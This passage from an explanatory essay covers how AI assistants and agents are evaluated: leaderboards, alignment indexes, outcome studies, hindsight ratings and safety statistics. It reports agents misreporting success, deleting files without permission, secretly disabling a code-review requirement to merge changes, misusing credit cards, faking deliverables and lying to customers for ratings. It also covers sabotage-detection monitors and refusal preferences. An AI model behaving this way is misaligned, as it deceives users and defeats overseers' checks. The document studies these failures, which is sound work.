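where E stands for the average over sessions. If users confirm success in 72% of one model's tasks and the average across models is 64%, the model's effect on that signal is +8 percentage points. Arena gives recent sessions more weight, calculates the effect for each signal, and averages the results into a score that it calls net improvement. On 13 August, Arena (2026) put Claude Opus 5 at +12.19% and GPT-5.6 Sol at +10.86%. These numbers are relative to the average model, so a model's score can fall when stronger ones join even if its own behaviour stays the same.

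The leaderboard started with five signals:

| Signal | What counts in the model's favour | Who or what supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on the task is an approval | The user |
| Praise against complaint | The user's messages contain more praise than complaint | The user |
| Response to correction | The user accepts the agent's fix | The user |
| Recovery from command errors | After its own mistake, the agent needs few tries to get a working command | The computer |
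| Invented tools | The agent doesn't call a tool that doesn't exist | The computer |

So three of the five signals still depended on the user's opinion. Arena's guide (2026), updated on 18 November, lists only four signals, because Arena no longer counts invented tools. Dropping that signal may have been sensible, since a measure on which nearly every model does well can't tell them apart. But because all the signals have equal weight, dropping it raised the share of the score that rests on users' reactions from 60% to 75%. By 22 November Arena was also showing results as index points. Fable 5.2 led the coding index by 107 points but was 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 on task completion alone.

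These opinions are better informed than the votes on Arena's other boards, because users brought the task, can open the files or run the program, and have often spent many turns on it. But users can still miss a mistake, and they may praise an agent that is pleasant about its failures.

Clicks also introduce a selection problem. Random assignment makes the two models' users comparable when sessions begin, but the users who click to approve or disapprove may still differ. Suppose each model succeeds at 60 tasks in 100, and half of the users whose tasks succeed click to approve. When tasks fail, half of the first model's users click to disapprove, but only a quarter of the second model's do, because it apologizes so well. If only tasks with a click count, the first model gets 30 approvals out of 50 clicks, or 60%, and the second gets 30 out of 40, or 75%.

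Arena sometimes switches models mid-session when a response is likely to fail and break the session. This helps the user, but if the session still counts towards the first model, the switch will hide some of that model's worst failures.

Of the signals in the index, the one on command errors comes closest to measuring recovery, but the guide defines it in two ways. One definition counts a command as a failure if the agent caused the error, and the other measures how few retries the agent needs to get back to a working command. An agent that makes many small mistakes and fixes each one immediately would do badly under the first definition and well under the second. The first is close to e in the recovery formula, and the second is close to r. Neither definition covers commands that run without error but do the wrong thing, such as deleting the wrong file.

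### What the records of agents' actions show

None of the four signals is a reliable way to detect an agent that falsely reports success. A user who reads that everything works may click to approve and thank the agent. When the leaderboard launched, Arena had noticed that agents sometimes left part of a request undone and presented the result as complete, which it called "bluffing". Most agents covered every part of a multi-part request, and openly unfinished work was more common than bluffing.

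On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. It counts three kinds of failure:

- An unauthorized action goes beyond what the user asked for or permitted.
- A false attribution ascribes something to the user that the evidence contradicts, such as a decision the user never made.
- A deceptive completion is a claim that a task is complete when it isn't.

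GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the top-scoring models, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. But Arena still found leading models deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks they never ran.

The index measures something that votes on replies don't, but it needs a lot of data to separate good models. If the sessions were evenly divided, each model had about 3,300. A failure that occurs in 1% of sessions would appear about 33 times, and the measured rate would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point. A model with a true rate of 1% and another with 1.3% could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

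Other researchers had a model judge read 8,600 records of people working with coding agents, and found serious misreporting of success in about 2% of sessions. Serious cases of an agent weakening or avoiding a check on its own work were about as common. In one, the agent needed a reviewer's approval to merge its changes into the main version of a project. It told the user that the automatic checks had passed and that it was merging the changes. It then switched off the review requirement, merged the changes and switched the requirement back on. The message to the user was short, clear and true, and only the record of commands showed that the agent had bypassed the review.

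If 1.8% of sessions include a serious case of misreporting, someone who runs 40 sessions has about an even chance of at least one. The true risk varies widely from person to person. One user's sessions accounted for almost half of the serious cases of avoiding checks, possibly because that user's unusually detailed code review rules gave the agents more rules to break.

Shapira and colleagues found similar contradictions when they invited 20 researchers to try to break their agents over two weeks. In several of the eleven cases they describe, an agent reported that it had completed a task, but the state of the system contradicted the report. In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent, called Ash, gave it a made-up password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its email setup instead, with the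 researcher's approval, and announced that the account reset was complete. It had cut off its own access to its mail without properly verifying that the secret was gone.

These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, gave the agents unrestricted command-line access, and did not follow the security recommendations of OpenClaw, the open-source software the agents ran on. They say that one counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, and that they weren't estimating a rate.

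Agents can also mishandle information when nobody is trying to trick them. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested three agents on 12 routine office and customer-service tasks, such as preparing handover documents for new employees and processing refunds. Baek, Noh and colleagues report in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that no agent was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks. Agents often completed a task but looked up information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong people. The researchers also found that what agents claimed didn't always match what they did.

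The institutes scored correctness and safety separately, since an agent that fails early can look safe. Suppose a task has ten safety criteria. One agent gives up after two steps and passes the only two criteria that apply by then, scoring 100%. Another finishes the job and passes nine of the ten, scoring 90%. Baek and colleagues therefore also tracked how often a criterion never applied. By contrast, a judge comparing only the final replies would probably favor the agent that finished, whatever it had disclosed on the way.

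A reply that refuses a dangerous request doesn't show whether the agent had already begun to act on it. In Arena's first agent safety ranking, from December 2026, open-weight models sometimes refused only after they had begun to act. Petrova and Burden's *Pressure Reveals Character* criticizes evaluations that ask a model in a single turn what it would do, instead of testing what it does over several turns.

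### Judging whole transcripts and finished work

Preference evaluations can compare more than single replies. A judge could compare two complete transcripts, with every command and its result, or two finished products. This would at least capture how errors compound. In the earlier example, the more reliable model's lead grew from 3 points to 210 when the judge compared whole tasks.

Some evaluators already compare finished work. Factory's *Agent Arena* (2025) gives two coding agents the same task, lets each work alone and then shows both results to human voters. Factory's own agent ranked first in December 2025, which is a reason to be cautious about the ranking, though not the method. Arena itself brought pairwise votes back only for images. According to its *Product Changelog* (2026), users of Agent Mode have been able to choose between two versions of an image since 21 October. Votes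 suit images because most of what matters about a picture is visible in it.

Much of what matters about a database isn't visible in the same way, and the finished work may also be faked. On a test made of freelance projects, an agent might use an image generator to imitate a 3D rendering, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A voter who saw only the picture could prefer it to an honest rendering. The finished work also doesn't show what else the agent did. Kapoor (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used language models to search agents' logs and found agents misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks. A booking confirmation wouldn't necessarily show whose card was charged. The risk has grown since 27 October, when Arena began letting its agents act in users' own Gmail, Google Drive and calendar accounts.

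Transcripts contain most of this evidence, but they can be very long. In Arena's data from June, 22% of recent sessions had at least 256,000 tokens of input in the final turn, and 8% had at least a million. At the reading speed assumed earlier for Wen and colleagues' passages, a person would need about 13 hours to read 256,000 tokens, and a comparison involves two transcripts.

Model judges can read long records faster than people and seem to judge them more accurately, though not reliably enough to establish whether an agent acted safely. In Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage*, the best model scored 0.87 at telling transcripts with hidden harmful actions from harmless ones, while people scored 0.65 after spending an average of 103 minutes on each transcript. The score is the probability that a judge finds a random harmful transcript more suspicious than a random harmless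 one, so guessing would score 0.5, and the best model would choose wrongly in about 13% of such pairwise comparisons.

That finding comes from 2025 models, and newer ones probably do better. The agents in that test were also trying to hide what they did, whereas an agent that carelessly deletes a file may leave an obvious trace. But the judges were looking for something harmful. A judge asked only which agent did the better job might pay more attention to the result and overlook the same action.

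In the study of the 8,600 coding sessions, the researchers tried to make their judge dependable by writing detailed definitions with worked examples, revising them after checking samples by hand, and having a second model argue against every serious case. The judge still had more difficulty with omissions than with actions. To notice that an agent never ran a required review, the judge has to check the whole transcript.

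Baek and colleagues made judging easier by dividing the assessment of each task into 5 to 15 factual yes-or-no questions about correctness and safety. For example, they asked whether any email disclosed an API key, a code that gives access to a service, rather than whether an email disclosed sensitive information. The judge looked for the key in the command that sent the email, so it could find the disclosure even if the agent's final message looked innocent. They still found cases where the automated judge interpreted a question differently from people, but readers can check answers to such narrow questions, which is hardly possible with a bare preference for one transcript over another.

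Asking which transcript is better also hides how serious a failure is, even if the judge is perfect. Suppose two agents are equally good except that one destroys a user's files in 2% of sessions. The judge always votes against it in those sessions, and the two split the rest evenly. The destructive agent still wins 49% of comparisons, which puts it only 7 Arena points behind the safe one. A win rate counts losing a user's files the same as a slightly untidy layout, since each loses the agent one comparison. If both agents destroy files in the same session, one of them may still be credited with a win.

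Counting failures separately, as the Alignment Index does, avoids this. If a failure leaves a trace in the system, a program can often find it without a judge. For the customer records, the agent or its user could have counted the phone numbers in both databases before deleting the old one.

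## Preferred answers, real outcomes and learning from outcomes

Counting the phone numbers in two databases is a way to check what an agent actually did. People usually cast preference votes earlier, after reading an answer but before anyone has acted on it. Their votes therefore record their opinion of the answer, not the outcome of using it.

The expected value of an answer to the person who asked is

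V(answer) = Σ P(decision | answer) × u(decision)

where the sum covers everything the person might decide after reading it, and u measures how well each decision turns out. A judge who reads the answer has to guess both parts. Someone who believes that daily ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril has u wrong. A pharmacist would get u right but could still misjudge the other part, because people misread good advice or ignore it.

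### Programmers who thought they were faster

People can misjudge even outcomes they have just experienced. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The 16 programmers in the trial had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks that took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

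| Source of the figure | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers thought they needed 80 minutes with it, when they needed 119.

The measured times also came from the programmers' own reports of how long they spent on each task, so their mistake probably wasn't about the hours they had worked. To estimate the effect of AI, they had to imagine doing the same task without it, because nobody had done any task both ways. The coin flips made it possible to compare times across tasks with and without AI.

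The trial was small, and the 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. These programmers also knew their large, mature projects very well, so AI could add less. Becker and colleagues caution that the tools may be useful in many other settings.

The slowdown probably no longer holds. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) studied ten of the same programmers and 47 new ones on more than 800 tasks. The original programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

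METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some programmers now ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record the time for each task.

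The 39-point gap between belief and measurement in the first trial is still informative because METR (2026) knew of no other study that had compared the two for the same people. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The increase in speed can exceed the increase in value because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as building an interactive dashboard that their project didn't much need.

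METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

A large individual speedup can also be real and still speed up the whole organization much less. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But the two figures measure different things. If half the work on a project becomes 12 times as fast and the other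 half doesn't change, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

### Good medical answers and poor decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested whether people who use a model benefit from its medical knowledge. In this Oxford-led trial, 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of everyday medical problems and imagined having them. They chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Some talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines or trusted health websites. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

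The researchers recorded how often a relevant condition came up at each stage:

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop happened partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The second drop happened because participants didn't recognize the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 39% were correct, which is little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

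The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people who used the models. The models were weaker at choosing what to do, averaging 56.3% correct even by themselves. People who used them got under 44.2% right, about the same as the control group.

Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One model reply recommended emergency care, and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

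Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for human users, both failed to predict these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using them got the matching scenario right. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and it did well on different scenarios than they did. A model can often predict how people will vote on an answer, but here it predicted poorly what they would do with one.

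The participants weren't ill, and the trial measured their decisions, not their health. The models were from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better on their own, but Bean and colleagues are unsure whether people using them would too. A model that asks about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, might prevent much of the first drop.

### Advice that people followed

Experts seem to prefer AI advice on personal problems to the top-voted advice on Reddit. In the two studies described in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), they ranked the AI advice higher overall, and for warmth and effectiveness. But their judgments of effectiveness were predictions, because they read the advice without seeing what happened to anyone who took it.

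In a UK AI Security Institute study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Their well-being was no better than the control group's.

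These findings are compatible, because AI advice could be better than Reddit's and still help no more than a friendly chat. The two groups also differed less than it sounds, since 59.5% of the control group said they too had followed advice from their conversation. One 20-minute conversation may also be too little to change how somebody feels weeks later. Still, the experts' rankings did not indicate that the average benefit might be so small.

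Medical chatbots can get good ratings in the same way. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Google offered US adults chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the conversations, and participants answered a survey right afterward. People who used the specialized versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, but neither the ratings nor the survey measured whether the appointment went better.

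### Experts comparing finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring an outcome than a chat vote does, because experts compare finished pieces of work. Its tasks were collected from professionals in 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. One example is building a spreadsheet or a set of slides from reference files. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled files from models and from a human professional, and each comparison took over an hour.

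Claude Opus 4.1 did best. The experts rated its work equal to or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 scored 38.8% and GPT-4o 12.4%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. TechRadar calls these win rates, but they include ties, as LIMA's 43% does. A rival's model came first, which is some reassurance that OpenAI hadn't tilted the test towards its own.

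An accountant with an hour and the original files can check a spreadsheet's formulas, which visitors to a voting site rarely do. But the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and appearance still mattered. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, including calculations. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Telling GPT-5 to check its files for errors and layout problems removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points, without changing the model.

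The experts may have been right to mark GPT-5 down, since a client can't use a report covered in black squares. But nobody in the study used any of the work, and if a budget rests on a wrong assumption about a supplier's prices, the mistake may appear only when the bills arrive. GDPval also gives the model everything it needs at the start, so it doesn't test whether the model would notice missing information, which caused problems for the users in Bean and colleagues' study.

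### How a model learns from results

Results can also train a model. In outcome-grounded learning, the model acts, something checks the result, and training makes the successful actions more likely.

Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The model makes eight attempts, and a program runs the same tests on each. Two attempts pass and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. Training then changes the model's parameters θ in proportion to

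Σ (rᵢ − r̄) × ∇ log P(attemptᵢ)

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and r̄ is the average. The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that attempt more likely. The two successes therefore become more likely and the six failures less likely, and the process repeats with new tasks.

Trainers don't have to specify what a good attempt looks like, so the model can learn methods they wouldn't have thought of. However, the reward doesn't identify which steps made an attempt succeed. Training also reinforces any useless steps in a successful attempt, and it takes many attempts to separate them from the useful ones.

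RLHF can use the same formula, but its reward comes from a reward model, which developers usually fit to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward is therefore a prediction of which answers people would prefer. The reward model may give a high score to a neat, well-commented program that crashes whenever a file is empty, while a test that includes an empty file would give it zero.

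The reliability of a checked result depends on the check. Wen and colleagues' programming model, for example, learned from real test results, but only from the easiest tests. In mathematics, the check usually compares only the final answer with a key, so a model can earn the reward despite faulty reasoning. Much of what people ask of an assistant, such as a letter of condolence, has no result that a program could check.

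### Judging with hindsight

Where no program can check the result, raters could at least wait until they know how things turned out, because how people feel when they make a choice may reveal little. In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot tried to persuade some of the buyers, but buyers' confidence that their chosen book was a good fit didn't differ significantly between conditions.

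Waiting for real consequences is slow and would let bad advice harm people, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated the consequences in *RLHS*. Their main test was an online shop where the chatbot could see each product's features but the customer could not, so a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution had to ask. A chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation can get higher ratings by falsely claiming that a television has 8K.

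In the researchers' version, the customer first decides whether to buy. A simulation then shows whether the product met the requirement, and the rater judges the chatbot after seeing the result. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so a false claim can't make the result look better.

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons per task, with a larger Llama model acting as customer and rater. They scored each outcome from −1 to 1, with −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and 1 for buying the cheapest product that met it. Satisfaction rose during training with both immediate and hindsight ratings, but the score fell below zero with immediate ratings and rose with hindsight ratings.

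They then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots, rate it, learn whether their purchase met the requirement, and rate it again:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

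A preference vote taken before the result would hardly have separated the two chatbots. If ratings were roughly normally distributed and people voted for the chatbot they rated higher, the one trained on immediate ratings would win about 51% of votes before the result, and the other would win about 71% of votes after it.

The two chatbots had the same starting model and differed only in when the rater judged, so the experiment is good evidence that timing matters. But the feedback used for training came from a model, the shoppers weren't spending their own money, and lying in the shop was unusually easy and had unusually clear consequences. One sentence can settle whether a television has 8K resolution, but career advice may take years to judge. A simulation of those years could be badly wrong, and a chatbot trained on that simulation would learn to give advice that works only there.

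Hindsight ratings are also still opinions. They are better informed, but a customer who never discovers a fault can't take it into account.

### What LIMA's win over DaVinci003 shows

DaVinci003, unlike LIMA, had been through RLHF, and Zhou and colleagues called LIMA's better result striking for that reason. They concluded that it demonstrated the power of pretraining and its importance relative to reinforcement learning. Readers who took this to mean that reinforcement learning adds little needed an argument like this:

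1. Crowd workers rated LIMA's answers equal to or better than DaVinci003's in 65% of comparisons.
2. Their votes track the abilities that matter.
3. The two models differ mainly in whether they had reinforcement learning.
4. If reinforcement learning added much, these 300 prompts would show it.
5. RLHF can stand for reinforcement learning in general.

The first premise is a fact about the votes. The second is doubtful because crowd workers also rated the imitation models far higher than their test scores justified. The third is false because LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different pretrained models.

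The fourth premise fails because the prompts barely tested what outcome-grounded learning improves. They asked for things like parenting advice, a shakshuka recipe and a comedy routine about a power company. The researchers used the AskReddit questions only in the test set because the top Reddit answers weren't necessarily reliable, so these prompts had no dependable answers to check against. One prompt did ask the model to act, by ordering a large pizza. LIMA offered a link, explained how to fill in the order, and noted that it couldn't place the order without the user's credit card. That was a sensible reply from a model with no tools, but voters could only compare it with another reply, while the obvious test for an agent would be whether the pizza arrived.

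Even a large gain in ability would barely have changed the win rate. Suppose that 5% of the prompts depended on careful reasoning, and reinforcement learning raised a model's success on them from 20% to 80%. On those prompts, the new model would beat the old one 80% of the time, counting ties as half. If the two models were equal on the other prompts, the new model's overall win rate would be 51.5%. That is well within the margin of error for 300 prompts, so the study would almost certainly not have detected the difference.

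The fifth premise fails because DaVinci003 was trained on people's preferences. Its defeat might be evidence against one use of RLHF in 2022, but it can't be evidence against a method that rewards checked results.

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided better evidence on that method in January 2025, when it described R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a pretrained model and, without first showing it any example answers, trained it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. The model's score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, a gain in correct answers too large to be a change of style. The pretrained model was the same before and after, a control that the comparison between LIMA and DaVinci003 lacked.

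Developers have since made this kind of training a standard part of building models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment as the areas of research behind the model. The model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but that score doesn't isolate the contribution of each area, so R1-Zero remains the cleaner test of reinforcement learning.

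Defenders of the LIMA view do have a good reply. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already does at least occasionally, so perhaps the ability was there all along and training just made it dependable. If a pretrained model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. In April 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University reported that, with enough tries per problem, pretrained models solved more problems than versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning. On this view, Zhou and colleagues were right that the abilities come from pretraining, and wrong only about how many examples it takes to bring them out.

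This reply explains well where abilities come from, but it is a much weaker reason to think that reinforcement learning adds little. Someone who asks one question gets one answer, and finding the right attempt among 256 takes a check or a person who already knows what to look for. The difference also grows when a task needs several successes in a row. If it needs three, a model with a 1% chance each time completes the task once in a million attempts, which is too rarely to be useful, while a model with a 70% chance completes it 34% of the time.

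The LIMA result still supports the narrower conclusion that a strong pretrained model needs few examples to write short replies that people like, and that training on preferences isn't the only way to produce them.

### Learning after release

A model that learned from results during training doesn't necessarily keep learning once people use it. LIMA's parameters stayed fixed after training, and most released assistants' parameters stay fixed until the developer trains a new version. An agent can still correct its errors within a task, and it may keep notes to read in later sessions. Its developer may also use records of its work to train a successor.

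Preference evaluations can't distinguish a system that improves in any of these ways from one that doesn't. Suppose two support agents each handle 70% of refund requests correctly in their first week. One records which refunds the bank rejected and why, and by the tenth week it gets 90% right, while the other still gets 70%. Voters would rate them equally in the first week, and might still do so in the tenth if the evaluator ran both agents without any saved notes, as is usual when prompts are meant to be independent.

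A rising score on a leaderboard wouldn't settle the matter, because the company may have replaced the model or the voters may have changed. To test for learning, an evaluator could give one copy of the system the results of its actions, withhold them from another copy, and set both the same new tasks:

learning effect = E[success | earlier results shown] − E[success | earlier results withheld]

where E is the average over the new tasks. A positive effect would show that the system had used the results, though not that it had drawn the right lesson from them. If the refund agent's only feedback were whether customers thanked it, it might learn to approve every request.

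## Why preference results cannot show that an assistant is safe

Preference evaluations can miss harm because the judge picks the answer that is better for the person who asked, and an unsafe answer may hurt somebody else. A refund agent that approves every request, for example, would get excellent ratings from customers while losing the shop money. Unsafe answers may also be so rare that a few hundred ordinary prompts never produce one.

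General safety is a claim about all the conditions in which people will use an assistant. In symbols, the claim is that for every condition c

P(serious harm | c) ≤ t

where t is the highest acceptable risk. The conditions include a user in a mental health crisis, a fraudster who words requests carefully, and an agent working overnight with access to a company's accounts. If the risk is above t in even one of them, the claim is false, however well the assistant does in the rest. Somebody also has to choose t, and it should be much lower for poisoning than for rudeness.

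### An average and a worst case

Suppose a judge compares assistants A and B on 100 prompts, and A wins 70. In one of A's 30 losses, a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a baby. A misplaces the decimal point and recommends ten times the correct dose. B's answers are duller throughout, but none could hurt anyone.

A won 70% of the comparisons but caused the only serious harm in the set by getting a dose wrong. The judge noticed the mistake and voted against A, but if A had got the dose right and won that comparison, its win rate would have been only one percentage point higher, at 71%.

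An average score weights each kind of request by its share of the test. If one request in 10,000 is an attempt at serious misuse, an assistant that helps with all of these and is otherwise harmless has an average failure rate of 0.01%. With a million requests a day, it would give dangerous help 100 times a day. The share of misuse attempts can also grow, because someone who finds a wording that works can reuse it and pass it on.

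### LIMA's thirty sensitive prompts

Zhou and colleagues did examine safety separately. Thirty of LIMA's 300 test prompts were potentially sensitive, and ten of those had malicious intent. The intervals show how little such small numbers can establish:

| Prompts | Safe answers | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sensitive prompts | 24 of 30 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| Malicious | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
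| Sensitive but not malicious | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |

LIMA's training data included only 13 toxic or malicious requests, with answers that refused some or all of the request and explained why. LIMA did respectably for so few examples. It refused outright to give a celebrity's address, for instance. But it was more likely to answer unsafely when the malicious intent was implicit, and someone who wanted to misuse an assistant would have good reason not to state their intent.

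The main vote could hardly have revealed this problem, because the six unsafe answers were 2% of the test. If LIMA lost all six comparisons with GPT-4 because its answers were unsafe, safe answers would have raised its score from 43% to 45%, a change smaller than the margin of error of about six points. The safety check also covered only LIMA, so it can't show whether GPT-4 or Claude would have handled the same prompts better.

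### What a clean record can show

Even a perfect score on 30 prompts would have been weak evidence of safety. If an assistant fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small p it is roughly

p ≈ 3 / n

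because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure makes the task harder. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 trials.

The trials also have to come from the situations where safety is in question. An assistant's answers to thirty thousand harmless recipe requests are almost no evidence of how it would respond to a suicidal teenager. No fixed sample is really adequate for testing deliberate misuse, because attackers change their requests when the old ones stop working.

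Arena has far more than 30,000 conversations, but a vote doesn't record whether either answer was harmful. Someone would have to check the answers, and if they missed half of the harmful ones, it would take twice as many trials with no harm found to show that harmful answers are rare.

### How people and models judge refusals

The safe response to a dangerous request is often to refuse it, but voters rarely vote for refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, examined 49,938 Arena comparisons of single replies. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled responses identified refusals and separated ethical ones, which cite harm, law or morality, from technical ones, which cite limits such as a lack of live data. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, while ordinary answers won 36%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons against ordinary answers.

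Some of the votes against ethical refusals were probably fair. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30% of the prompts that led to these refusals, and the others included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. However, refusals won only slightly more often on the flagged prompts (11% of comparisons) than on the rest (7%).

Model judges are kinder to refusals. In a companion study, Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs. These are the results for ethical refusals:

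| Judge | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 32% |

The jump from 8% to 31% is partly because GPT-4o called fewer ties than people did, while voting against refusals about as often. A large gap remains when ties are left out. The gap is much smaller for technical refusals, which won 26% of decisive votes from people, 31% from GPT-4o and 27% from Llama. Pasch suggests that safety training has taught the models to rate ethical refusals highly, but couldn't test this in the study and doesn't say whether the people or the models are right.

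A preference for answers or for refusals does not measure safety. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix needs an answer, and a judge that prefers refusals may reward an assistant for withholding it. Suppose one assistant refuses 3% of prompts, another answers them all, and the two are otherwise equal. The first assistant will be about 10 Arena points behind if voters always prefer the answer, but the same assistant will be about 10 points ahead if a model judge always prefers the refusal. Neither score depends on whether the refused requests were dangerous.

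Refusals also make some users leave. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared cases where a model refused a risky prompt with cases where it answered a nearly identical one. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with reasonably precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The method assumes that the refused and answered prompts don't differ in any other way, which is plausible for near-duplicates but not certain.

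A company that wants to keep its users therefore has a commercial reason to refuse less. But if someone asks for help with a crime and gives up after a refusal, the refusal may have worked. Users can also dislike a refusal that spares them a false answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were more satisfied with invented answers than with a statement that the system couldn't answer.

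### Model judges of harm

An evaluator can have a model classify each answer as harmful or harmless, instead of asking which answer is better. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four such classifiers on responses from four open-weight models. The researchers had altered requests or repeated them many times to get around the models' safety training. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, the classifiers were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

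That finding applies to an unusually difficult sample. People labelled only the responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The four classifiers were also older, specialized models, and a current general-purpose model might do much better.

People considered only 1,437 of the responses that the first judge flagged to be harmful, or about 22%. (The paper's text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts are clear.) False alarms like these can make an attack look more successful than it is. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false success. In one comparison, the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

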